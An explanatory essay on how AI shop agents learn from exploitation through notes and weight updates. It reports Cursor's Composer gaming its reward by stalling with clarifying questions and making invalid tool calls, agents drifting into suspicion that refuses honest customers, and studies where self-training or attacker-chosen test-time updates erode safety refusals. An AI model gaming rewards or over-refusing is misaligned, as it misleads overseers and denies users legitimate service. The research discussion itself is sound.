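The effect of the shop agent's note about Dana depends heavily on the rule the agent writes in it. As an invented example, suppose that of the next 100 customers with codes, 96 have genuine ones, including Dana, two try SPRING50, and two have made up their own.

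| Rule the agent takes from the episode | Fake codes stopped | Genuine codes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse SPRING50 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 96 |
| Refuse any code from Dana | 0 of 4 | 1 of 96 |
| Refuse every customer's code | 4 of 4 | 96 of 96 |
| Check every code against the list of issued codes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 96 |

The last two rules both apply to every customer with a code, but one has the agent assume customers are dishonest, while the other has it check whether the code is real. Breadth alone doesn't make a rule bad. The agent lost the $20 because it accepted a code without looking it up, and it would have made the same mistake with anyone, so a general check is warranted. To write that rule, however, the agent has to work out that the missing check caused the loss. It could more easily write "A customer cheated me," which is an equally accurate summary.

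Even a precise note can change how an agent treats people the note doesn't mention. After reading "Dana used SPRING50, which we never issued", an agent may become warier of the next person with a discount code.

### What happens when the agent rewrites its notes

The agent may also rewrite the note many times. When it merges new entries with old ones, it can easily lose the conditions attached to a lesson. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an extreme case from an older system, in which a model rewrote its entire memory at every step. One rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved with no memory.

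Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeatedly rewriting notes does damage even when every experience is useful. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory and had it keep updating its notes from the correct solutions. It then solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it condensed all the solutions in one pass instead, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated updates caused the drop. Choosing only puzzles the model had already solved probably exaggerates the drop. Over ten runs on a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 38.5%.

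This happened partly because models merged experiences that only looked alike and dropped the conditions under which each lesson held. In a simulated household, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent when it had to clean the object first. In the shop, the agent might merge the note about Dana's code with one about a forged company document into the rule "customers fabricate evidence". Both episodes happened, but the rule would also apply to an honest customer with a receipt.

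Rewriting can also make a lesson too narrow. When the agents kept seeing puzzles of one kind, their notes came to fit those exact puzzles and failed on simple variations. An agent that sees SPRING50 ten times might learn to refuse that code reliably but still accept SUMMER50.

One remedy is to keep the original records. In a test on the same kind of puzzle, GPT-5.4 reached 43.2% accuracy when it rewrote its notes in place, 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw episodes. Raw records also matched or beat distilled lessons in most of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' other comparisons.

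Liang and colleagues also found that transcripts usually did less harm than notes. In scenarios that called for asking the user, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about a third of episodes with the transcript and about 80% with its note. But when the agent had to carry out a batch of decisions marked as already reviewed, one of which was harmful, the rate was about 83% with either. Complete records also take up more and more space, which is why systems summarise them.

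### Notes that carry their conditions

A short note can still record where it applies. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents should write down the task, the occasion and who gave a permission, and should treat a remembered preference as evidence rather than an instruction when the stakes are high. The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores each memory with conditions for when to use it and when to avoid it. A separate check compares these conditions with what the agent could observe before it acted. If the agent used the memory in the wrong situation, the check can add that situation to the conditions for avoiding it.

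In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) go further and test each lesson before storing it. Their system writes the lesson as a hypothesis that states when it applies, what the agent should do differently and what result to expect. It then tries the lesson on three kinds of cases: those where it should help, those that look similar but where it may not apply, and those the agent already handles well. Depending on the results, the system stores the lesson, narrows its conditions and tests it again, or rejects it.

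In one run the system stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had looked useful on their intended cases but had failed on about 23% of the cases designed to catch overgeneralisation. Without those cases, the share of stored lessons that did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Without the narrowing step, success on WebArena fell from 39.8% to 37.1%. These comparisons are better evidence than the system's lead over its rivals, many of which ran on different models.

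In the shop, one test case could be an honest customer with a genuine code. The rule "refuse every customer's code" would fail this test, while the rule to check the list would pass. But the method needs an automatic way to tell whether the agent acted correctly. The shop can look up a code but may be unable to check whether a customer's parcel really arrived broken. The method would therefore help most against tricks that a simple check could have stopped anyway.

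### One memory per customer or one for all

The shop could give each customer a separate memory, which the software loads only when that customer returns. Whatever the agent wrote about Dana would then affect only Dana. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how memory makes agents too agreeable, lists applying one person's memories to someone else as a recurring failure, and concludes that agents have to keep track of whom a memory applies to. With separate memories, the software would do this instead of the model.

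If an agent keeps a separate memory for each customer, every customer can use each trick once. If 50 people try SPRING50 and each gets $20 off, the agent loses $1,000. An agent with one shared memory could lose $20 and refuse the other 49, if it wrote the right note and retrieved it each time. Separate memories also do little against a customer who opens a new account. But a bad note in a shared memory affects everyone, whether the agent wrote it by mistake or an exploiter planted it.

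*The Memory Trap* offers some indirect evidence on this choice. The permission and feedback notes each concerned a single user, and the agent overgeneralised them from one of that user's tasks to another. A separate memory for each user would not have prevented those failures, because it stops a lesson from spreading between users but not between one user's tasks. Liang and colleagues leave agents that share memory across users to future work.

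A shared memory can also carry warnings. In Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, each entry comes with a note on the risks of reusing it and a usefulness score Q, which starts at 0.5. After a task, the system updates the score of each memory it used:

Q_new = Q + αc(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, c is the memory's estimated contribution to the result, and α is the learning rate. With α at 0.2 and c at 1, one success raises the score from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second raises it to 0.68.

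This would weed out an overbroad rule such as "refuse every customer's code" if the shop counts success as honest customers getting their discounts, because the rule's score would fall quickly. But if success means that nobody gets a discount with a fake code, the rule succeeds every time and its score climbs towards 1.

The shop could also divide its notes by subject. Every session could use the fact that SPRING50 is not a valid code, since it is about the shop, while a note that Dana tried to use the code would go in Dana's file. But someone has to sort the notes, and if the agent does it, it has to judge how widely each lesson applies. The permission notes required the same judgement, and 93% of them were too broad.

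## How exploitation could change the weights

When an agent learns through its weights, software calculates a small change to the model's parameters after the episode, without the agent or anyone else writing a rule about Dana. The direction of that change depends on what the calculation is meant to improve, which may have nothing to do with the $20.

Most such updates use gradient descent. The software scores how wrong the model's output was, calculates which small changes to the weights would lower that score fastest, and makes them. Researchers call the score the loss, but "error" avoids confusion with financial losses.

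### Three kinds of update

Test-time training usually works by having the model predict each next token of its current input. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, write the basic rule as

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

Here W stands for the weights, ℓₜ for the error in predicting the token at step t, η for the step size, and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. Their three-billion-parameter research model uses a version of this rule to compress a long text into some of its layers, so it doesn't have to keep the whole text in context. If the text were a conversation with a trickster, the model would get better at predicting how such conversations go.

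Titans, a design from Google Research, has a separate memory network that changes during use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, update it with a rule that, with the letters for its two coefficients changed, reads

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, where Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ − bₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

M is the memory network, x is the new input and S is "surprise". The gradient is large when the input differs from what the memory predicts, so surprising events change the memory more. Google's *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a banana peel in a financial report. The term aₜSₜ₋₁ carries over some earlier surprise, so that the memory also stores what comes just after a surprising event. The journalist who told Claudius it was a Soviet vending machine would therefore probably change the memory more than a trader who ran a money pump through polite, ordinary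 swaps, though the trader could cost the owner just as much.

*ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, instead uses the term "test time memorization", because learning typically doesn't carry over once the memory is cleared. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original Titans paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a prototype called Hope, in which some parts change quickly and soon forget, while others change slowly and retain what they learn.

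Test-time training can also continue throughout an agent's task, so that each update changes the agent that produces the next stretch of training text. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that this helps when new information keeps arriving but can amplify drift when the agent gets stuck and repeatedly trains on similar text. To counter this, they gave less weight to repeated phrases, which raised success on AlfWorld's household tasks by up to 5 points. A customer who makes the same plea in dozens of messages might create the kind of repetition that leads to drift.

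In self-generated fine-tuning, the model writes its own training material. From an experience e it produces a set of examples D, and then learns to predict them:

D ~ p_θ(· | e), then θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ; D)

When a model writes its own training examples, its interpretation of events goes into its weights. An agent that mistook a swindle for a good deal would train itself on that mistake. SEAL, which is still a research system, directs its own updates with data it generates. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 24 papers on test-time training and related kinds of memory, and placed SEAL at the middle of three levels of evidence. SEAL improves at tasks after training on its own data, but that doesn't show that it would remember something a user mentioned once and act on it later.

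Reinforcement learning from live use makes an action more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. The simplest rule is

θ′ = θ + ηr∇log π_θ(a | s)

where π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and r is the reward. The other two rules, in their basic form, have no term for how well things turned out.

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that trains a personal agent this way. A second model reads the user's reply to each action and scores the action +1, −1 or 0. With simulated users, the agent adapted to each user's preferences in about ten sessions. The framework also turns corrections such as "you should have checked the file first" into hints about what to do differently, which give the agent more information than a −1 alone.

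Research on updating weights during use is growing fast, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found 87 papers on it. The code editor Cursor already applies reinforcement learning from live use.

### One concession, different lessons

The effect of each rule is easiest to see in a model with a single weight. Suppose an agent concedes to a trickster with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 0.5. The agent concedes, the owner loses $20, and the software makes one update with a step size of 1. The gradient of log σ(θ) is 1 − σ(θ), which is 0.5 here.

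| What the update uses | New θ | Chance of conceding next time |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript of the concession, to be predicted | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A reward of −1 because the owner lost money | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A reward of +1 because the customer was pleased | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| A reward of 0 because nobody noticed | 0 | 0.50 |

Training the model to predict the transcript makes the concession more likely, as does rewarding the model for pleasing the customer. Neither update accounts for the $20. If the transcript included the owner's complaint, the model would learn to predict complaints after concessions. A capable model might use that knowledge to avoid conceding, but the update doesn't train it to do so.

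Training on a transcript in which the agent refused would instead lower θ to −0.5. If the software trained on every conversation, the two effects would cancel on average, because θ would rise by 1 − p with probability p (when the agent concedes) and fall by p with probability 1 − p (when it refuses). One agent could still change a lot by chance, since three concessions in a row would raise its probability of conceding from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.71 and then 0.76. If the software kept only the conversations that left customers happy, it would train on the concessions but not the refusals, so the probability would only rise.

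Real updates use much smaller steps, and a small shift in probability may not change what a model does. Song and colleagues trained models of three sizes on invented facts, with a single update on each fact. The updates reduced the models' error on both the text and the right answers to questions about it, but the models recalled none of the facts when they had to answer freely. An update after one swindle could likewise make the agent slightly more inclined to refuse, but not enough for it to actually do so.

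Many reinforcement-learning methods also need several attempts at the same task. One of them, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each attempt's own reward. If an agent makes 16 attempts, concedes in all of them and gets −1 each time, every reward equals the average and the weights don't change. A shop also can't repeat the same negotiation with a real customer 16 times. The Dwarkesh Podcast calls tasks "grindable" if an agent can try them many times in parallel in a simulator, and gives Amazon's checkout as an example of a task that isn't. Haggling with a stranger isn't grindable either, unless the developer builds a convincing simulation of the stranger.

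### Cursor's live updates

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, say it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. They explain the reward with a simplified scheme: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

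0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. A model trained by this method became the default in Cursor. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns in much the same way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. Cursor can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups to the improved version.

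These updates partly fit the direct channel. Cursor's staff decided to keep retraining the model, designed the reward and built the tests, but nobody reads each conversation and chooses what the model should learn from it. If many users exploited such a model in the same way, the experience could change its weights without anyone deciding that it should, or even knowing about the trick.

Cursor's Composer model has already learned an unintended behavior from live use. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Without intervention, edits would have become much rarer. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

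A shop agent could develop something like defensive suspicion for the same reason. Suppose that, of the same 100 customers with discount codes, the 96 honest ones bring in $5 each and the four with fake codes cost the shop $20 each. Accepting every code earns $480 − $80 = $400, so training on profit would favor accepting them all over refusing them all. But if the reward counts only losses to fraud, accepting every code scores −80 and refusing every code scores 0. Training would then push the agent to turn everyone away, even if it could accurately estimate that 96% of its customers were honest.

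Cursor also used to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts these calls as failures. A shop that left disputed sales out of its training data could create a similar loophole.

Composer typically gets user feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a shop owner may find a fraud only when doing the monthly accounts. The agent might be trained on the customer's thanks weeks before anyone discovers the theft, and later training could account for the loss only if someone linked it to the original conversation.

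### How far a lesson spreads through the weights

In the toy model, θ affects only how the agent treats tricksters, but real weights affect many behaviors at once. Suppose θ also affects how the agent treats honest customers, and it grants their requests with probability σ(θ + 2), where the 2 is added because honest requests look more convincing. Before the loss, it grants 88% of them. After the update with a reward of −1, it concedes to tricksters less often, but it also grants only 82% of honest requests. How much a real agent's caution spreads to honest customers would depend on how well the model already distinguishes them from tricksters.

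In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated matters. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several findings that training can weaken a model's safety well beyond its intended target, even when the training data are harmless. Researchers chose the bad examples in the emergent misalignment experiments on purpose, so the results show that a model can generalise this widely, but not that an ordinary swindle would make it do so.

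Agents that train themselves provide evidence closer to the direct channel. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after they trained on material they had generated. In one system, for example, a single model invents coding tasks and then solves them. Safety scores fell for every model trained on its own material, and the decline was gradual in the two models tracked through 200 training steps.

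They also tested SEAgent, a computer-use agent that looks for its recent failures and generates harder tasks to practise on. Before this training, the agent refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, which try to trick visitors into giving up passwords or money. Afterwards it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. This is probably because its training counted unfinished tasks as mistakes, but not clicks on phishing sites. The result might have been different if someone had marked each of those clicks as a failure.

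Test-time training can weaken safety even when nobody supplies harmful examples. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested seven open models on 50 harmful requests, sampling ten answers to each. Before any training on the requests, the models gave at least one unsafe answer to 4% of them on average. After a few steps of training on the request itself, the average rose to 17%. When an attacker could also choose some of the training examples, it reached 95%.

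The plain version barely affected the two largest models, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Antonelli and colleagues took their settings from smaller models, though, so they may have underestimated the effect. The systems they studied also discard the new weights after each query, so the damage lasts for a single answer. If a system kept its updates, the damage might build up over many conversations, but the experiments didn't test that.

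In test-time reinforcement learning, a model drafts many answers to the same question, and the answers that match the most common one are rewarded. In the toy model, an agent whose probability of conceding starts above 0.50 would usually concede in most of its drafts, so training would raise that probability further. An agent that starts below 0.50 would drift towards refusing. A single earlier loss could therefore determine which way the agent drifts, by moving the probability to 0.38 or 0.62.

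In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern by training five small models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful requests. One model, Qwen 1.5B, initially complied with 36% of the harmful requests in one set and 82% in another. Training on the first set lowered its compliance with those requests to 2%, while training on the second raised it to 94%, as majority voting would predict.

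But an even smaller Qwen model went from complying with 74% of the second set to 0%. According to Khattar and colleagues, refusals have an advantage because the system compares only the endings of the answers, and refusals tend to end in the same few words while harmful answers all end differently. Refusals can therefore be the largest group of matching answers even when most answers comply. For a shop agent, the outcome might depend on whether it words its concessions or its refusals more uniformly, regardless of which costs money.

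The training also affected unrelated skills. One Llama model initially scored 22.0% on the maths problems. It scored 31.5% after training without the harmful requests, but 18.1% after training with one set of them mixed in. When the researchers mixed in harmless instructions instead, three models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, apparently because the training rewarded following instructions in general. An update meant to make a shop agent more obliging to honest customers could therefore also make it easier to trick.

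All these tests measured whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they lose money to a trader. Most used much smaller models than the ones that run shops. The results make it plausible that a weight update after exploitation would have side effects, but they give little evidence of how large those would be in a frontier model.

### How long a lesson lasts

A lesson in the weights can spread, but the network can also lose it when it learns something new, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first observed this over 35 years ago in tiny networks, and Transformer reports that it is just as hard to avoid in large language models. It happens because a network stores everything in the same connections, whereas the human brain first stores new memories separately, in the hippocampus.

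The toy model forgets quickly too. After the loss, θ is −0.5 and the agent concedes with probability 0.38. If it concedes to the next customer, who is pleased, and the software gives it a reward of +1, the gradient is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so θ rises to 0.12 and the probability to 0.53. This one reward more than reverses the effect of the loss, because the update is larger when the rewarded action was unlikely.

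IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the standard remedies into replay, in which the model revisits or regenerates earlier data; regularisation, which limits how far important weights can shift; and designs that add capacity for new skills. As a simple safeguard, Tandon and colleagues add a second layer to each block that changes during use. This layer stays fixed and holds what the model learned in its original training.

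Each of these remedies protects whatever the developer wants to keep. Replay could remind a shop agent of past frauds after a long run of honest customers, if someone had labelled them as frauds. If the shop had recorded them as successful sales, replay would reinforce the mistake. Protecting the original weights would help preserve the model's safety training, but it would also preserve any weakness the model had from the start, such as a readiness to say yes.

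### Inspecting and undoing the change

A bad rule is easier to find and delete in a note than in the weights, and Das and colleagues show how useful a readable record can be. Their agents had fixed weights but could change their own instructions, memory and tools. Each agent ran beside a copy that couldn't change itself, and an automated judge checked whether a later safety failure came from a particular saved change. An agent whose weights are updated can also be compared with an unchanged copy, but the judge couldn't read the new rule in the weights. The owner would have to test the agent with honest and dishonest customers and infer the rule from its behaviour.

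Such tests can miss what the next update will do. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, proved that no test based only on a model's answers can guarantee that it will still behave well after its weights change. Two models can give identical answers to every question yet respond differently to the same update, because they store the same behaviour in different weights. The researchers built language models that passed standard safety tests and then misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data. They trained these models to fail this way, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models are so fragile. But it means that a developer who updates a model every five hours has to test every new version, as Cursor does.

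Developers can undo a weight update by restoring an earlier version of the model, but they lose everything else it has learned since. If Monday's update made a shop agent too suspicious and Tuesday's taught it the new price list, restoring Sunday's version removes both. Developers can instead store the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the unchanged model. The owner can remove the adapter without changing the original model, but the lessons inside the adapter remain mixed together.

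Adapters also limit how many users a lesson affects. A firm could train one for each shop, or even each customer, and leave the model unchanged for everyone else. But IBM's Gabe Goodhart points out that developers rely on fixed weights to build trust, because what worked yesterday should work today, and that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users. An owner could no longer assume that an agent that resisted a trick in one shop would resist it in another.

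Notes and weight updates can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one body of code or querying one database. The model had nine billion parameters, and its notes were raw records of earlier attempts rather than summaries. Its average success rate was 28.8% with no learning, 49.4% when it could read its records, and 51.6% when GRPO also updated its weights.

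The records showed where things were, so the agent looked things up less, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. Adding GRPO helped restore those checks. This is encouraging for agents that people try to trick, since Liang and colleagues found that notes can lead an agent to drop checks it needs. But an automatic grader scored every attempt, and there were 16 attempts per round. A shop that can't reliably tell when a sale is a swindle couldn't give its agent the same training.

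When many users share one set of weights, a trick also has to be common before the model learns much from it. In the toy model, if the software averages an update over 1,000 conversations and only one contains a damaging concession, the probability of conceding falls from 0.5000 to 0.4999. If the trick spreads to 300 of the 1,000, the probability falls to 0.46 for every user. A good note can stop the trick after the first case, but only for agents that share the note.

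## Whether avoiding exploitation requires coherent preferences

A long-standing argument in AI safety holds that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose money to anyone who finds the flaw, so an agent that gets good enough at avoiding losses should end up with coherent preferences. If that is right, repeated exploitation would gradually make an agent coherent, provided that it notices its losses and its notes or weights change as a result.

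### The argument for coherence

Omohundro presented an early version of the argument at a conference in 2008 and published it the next year as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In his example, a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Other agents have an incentive to look for such flaws and profit from them. He concluded that markets push agents towards rational behaviour, much as competition between species does in evolution.

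He also noted that this pressure acts only on flaws that competitors are already exploiting. He expected a self-improving AI to examine its own design and remove every flaw it could without using too many resources. An agent that learns only from its losses faces only the pressure from exploitation. If traders exploit its circular preferences among A, B and C, it has a reason to change those, but it has no experience that would alert it to a similar circle among D, E and F.

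Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extends the argument from circular preferences to inconsistent exchange rates. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 fewer apples than she started with. She gave 4 apples for each orange but accepted only 2 and 3 apples in return, and no single value for an orange would justify all three trades. Yudkowsky calls such a strategy dominated, because another available strategy does strictly better. He argues that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must act as if it had consistent values, though he grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation.

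Grace thinks incoherence creates pressure of unknown strength for an agent to change. She guesses that the reformed agent would be much like the original, but less conflicted. For example, an agent that was indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one would more likely settle on twelve than develop an entirely new taste.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Completeness rules out gaps in an agent's preferences, and transitivity rules out circles. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to losing its shop, it would accept some small enough risk of losing the shop to get $20 rather than $10, and would refuse some larger risk. Independence requires an agent that prefers tea to coffee to prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, if the other 50% brings the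 same thing in both cases. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

Their theorem doesn't mention exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited in this debate shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Some don't mention such strategies, others constrain only the agent's beliefs, and one assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The argument therefore needs a money pump against violations of each axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the most extensive attempt, by Johan Gustafsson, who first argues for completeness and then relies on it to argue for the other three axioms.

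*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) finds that an agent can violate the continuity axiom without being exploitable. Suppose an agent refuses any risk of losing its shop. It would pay a cent to remove any such risk, whether 10%, 0.01% or smaller. That may be unwise, but each payment reduces the risk, so the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss. It would therefore not learn to accept small risks from money pumps alone.

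### Why a capable agent might stay exploitable

Bales also doubts that capable AI systems would make themselves immune to the pumps that do work. Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Each director's preferences are coherent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably keep voting this way because nobody exploits these preferences, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the harm from exploitation.

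Immunity to money pumps matters little unless someone would actually use one against the agent. To do so, they would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the goods to trade. Coherent preferences also don't protect against the usual ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters supply false information, and employers and governments can use economic power or threats.

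Many of the losses in the office shops were of this ordinary kind. The journalist with the forged board minutes needed Claudius to believe them, whatever its preferences among the goods on sale. An agent with perfectly coherent preferences could also have believed the minutes and given everything away, because the coherence axioms don't require an agent to check documents.

Making an agent coherent also takes effort that a developer could otherwise spend on, say, teaching it to judge prices. It can require an impractical amount of computation, too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof that agents can make consistent choices in a reasonable time for some simple kinds of utility function, but for a large class of others can only approximate them.

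The last drawback Bales describes arises when an AI system with circular preferences among A, B and C designs a successor without the circle, by making it prefer A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A. The original prefers C to A, so it regards this as paying for something worse. An agent that writes notes for its later sessions is in much the same position. A note that removed the circle would lead tomorrow's agent to spend the owner's money on swaps that today's agent thinks are bad.

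Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts a weaker claim, that exploitation pushes AI systems closer to coherence in the situations they are likely to meet, especially where exploitation is a serious risk. An agent that learns from its losses fits this claim, because it would fix the flaws that have cost it money and might never discover the rest.

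### Ways to break the cycle

Even where the pressure is strong, an agent can stop a loss in several ways. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and has just lost $3 in a series of swaps that ended back at A. The trader returns while the agent holds A and offers C, then B, then A, at $1 a swap. How the agent responds depends on what it learned the first time.

| What the agent learned | What it pays | What it ends up with | Are its preferences still circular? |
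|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3 a round | A | Yes |
| Prefer A to C | $0 | A | No |
| Prefer C to B | $1 | C | No |
| Prefer B to A | $2 | B | No |
| Never take back anything it gave up | $2 | B | Yes |
| Avoid this trader | $0 | A | Yes |
| Stop trading | $0 | A | Yes |

Three of the lessons each make the agent coherent by reversing one preference. If it learns to prefer A to C, its ranking becomes A, B, C. If it learns to prefer C to B, the ranking becomes C, A, B, and if it learns to prefer B to A, it becomes B, C, A. Reversing two preferences would give the three remaining orders. Yudkowsky makes the same point about pizza toppings, where at least six consistent orderings would each stop the loss. The loss gives the agent a reason to adopt some consistent ranking but no reason to choose one over another. Even if the agent stays close to its starting point, as Grace guesses it will, three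 of the rankings are equally close.

The choice may therefore depend on how the agent happens to explain the loss. Suppose it blames the last swap, because that swap returned it to where it began. If it started with A, it gave up B for A in the last swap, so it would learn to prefer B to A and would now rank A last. If it started with B, it gave up C for B in the last swap, so it would learn to prefer C to B and would now rank C first. A trader who could predict how the agent assigns blame could choose the agent's new preferences by choosing where to start the circle.

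An agent could follow a simpler rule and refuse to take back anything it gave up, but this only limits the loss. The agent still pays $1 for C and $1 for B before it refuses A. It ends up with B and $2 less, although it would have paid another dollar to get A back. By its own preferences, it is therefore worse off than if it had completed the round. The rule helps later by stopping the trader from repeating the circle, so the agent loses $2 instead of the $300 it would have lost over a hundred rounds.

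The loss also grows with the number of goods in the circle. With ten instead of three, the agent would pay $9 before the rule stopped it. If the agent forgets overnight what it gave up, the trader can start again the next morning. He might also offer A in a new box, hoping the agent will treat it as something else.

An agent that follows this rule makes exactly the same trades as one that has learned to prefer B to A, so an observer could easily conclude that both had become coherent. To tell them apart, a tester could erase the record of earlier swaps from a copy of each agent, give each copy B, and offer to swap it for A for $1. The coherent agent would refuse, but the other would pay.

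The last two lessons leave the agent's preferences alone and change whom it deals with. By avoiding the trader, the agent loses only whatever honest business he might have brought. If it stops trading altogether, nobody can pump it, but it also earns nothing. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, adds that an agent may gain by coming to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even at its own expense, and letting others know. A trader who expects the agent to spend $10 on punishing him has little reason to take $3. The agent's preferences can be coherent in this case, but exploitation has given it a new value.

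### When the agent can't compare two options

The agent could also delete its preference for C over A without replacing it. It would then prefer A to B and B to C, but have no preference between A and C. The trader could offer to swap C for the agent's A for free, then charge $1 to swap B for C and another $1 to swap A for B. The agent might accept all three trades and lose $2 a round. But its preferences no longer give it a reason to accept the free swap, and it can refuse without giving up anything it prefers.

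This kind of gap, which violates completeness, differs from indifference. Suppose an agent that books travel has no preference between a week by the sea and a week in the mountains. If it were indifferent, a $1 discount on the seaside trip would make it prefer that trip. If it cannot compare the two, it may still have no preference after the discount. It might be unable to compare them because its owner values both sea air and mountain walks but has never said how to weigh them.

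Such an agent still has to book something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) says that people often handle such cases by ruling out the clearly worse options and then using a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. It adds that data collection for machine learning, including for language models, tends to overlook this and force people to choose. A trained model may therefore give a definite answer where the people who supplied the data had no real preference.

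The standard money pump against incomplete preferences relies on these arbitrary choices. Call the seaside trip A, the mountain trip B, and the seaside trip with $1 less in the owner's account A−. The agent prefers A to A− but cannot compare B with either. It holds a booking for A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept again, leaving it with A− when it could have kept A. If it decides each swap by flipping a coin, it has a one in four chance of making both swaps and losing the dollar.

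Thornley's answer is a rule that the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B then refuses to trade B for A−, because A− is worse than A. It keeps B, which is no worse than A by its own preferences, so it has lost nothing. The rule blocks the money pump but leaves the agent's preferences incomplete, so it could still pick either A or B in a fresh choice between them.

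One reply to Thornley was that a trader could swap incomparable goods in whichever direction makes the money pump work, since an agent with no preference between them has no reason to object. But an agent that remembers it could have had A has a reason to refuse A−, a worse version of A, even though it has no preference between A− and B.

Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences aren't circular and that the agent can foresee both the offers it will get and its own later choices. If the preferences are circular, the rule can forbid every option. In the original cycle, suppose the agent gives up A for C and then refuses B, because B is worse than A. The trader now offers to sell A back for another dollar. Keeping C is worse than B, which the agent turned down, and buying A back is worse than having kept it. An agent can handle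 gaps in its preferences by remembering its history, but circular preferences force it to act against at least one of them.

### What the rule requires of memory

The rule depends on the agent remembering what it turned down. If the agent swaps A for B and its session ends with no record of the swap, it starts the next session holding B and has no reason to refuse A−. A trader who knows this can wait a day between offers. An ordinary sales ledger may not be enough, because if the owner had offered A or B and the agent had picked B, the ledger would show that it received B but not that it could have had A.

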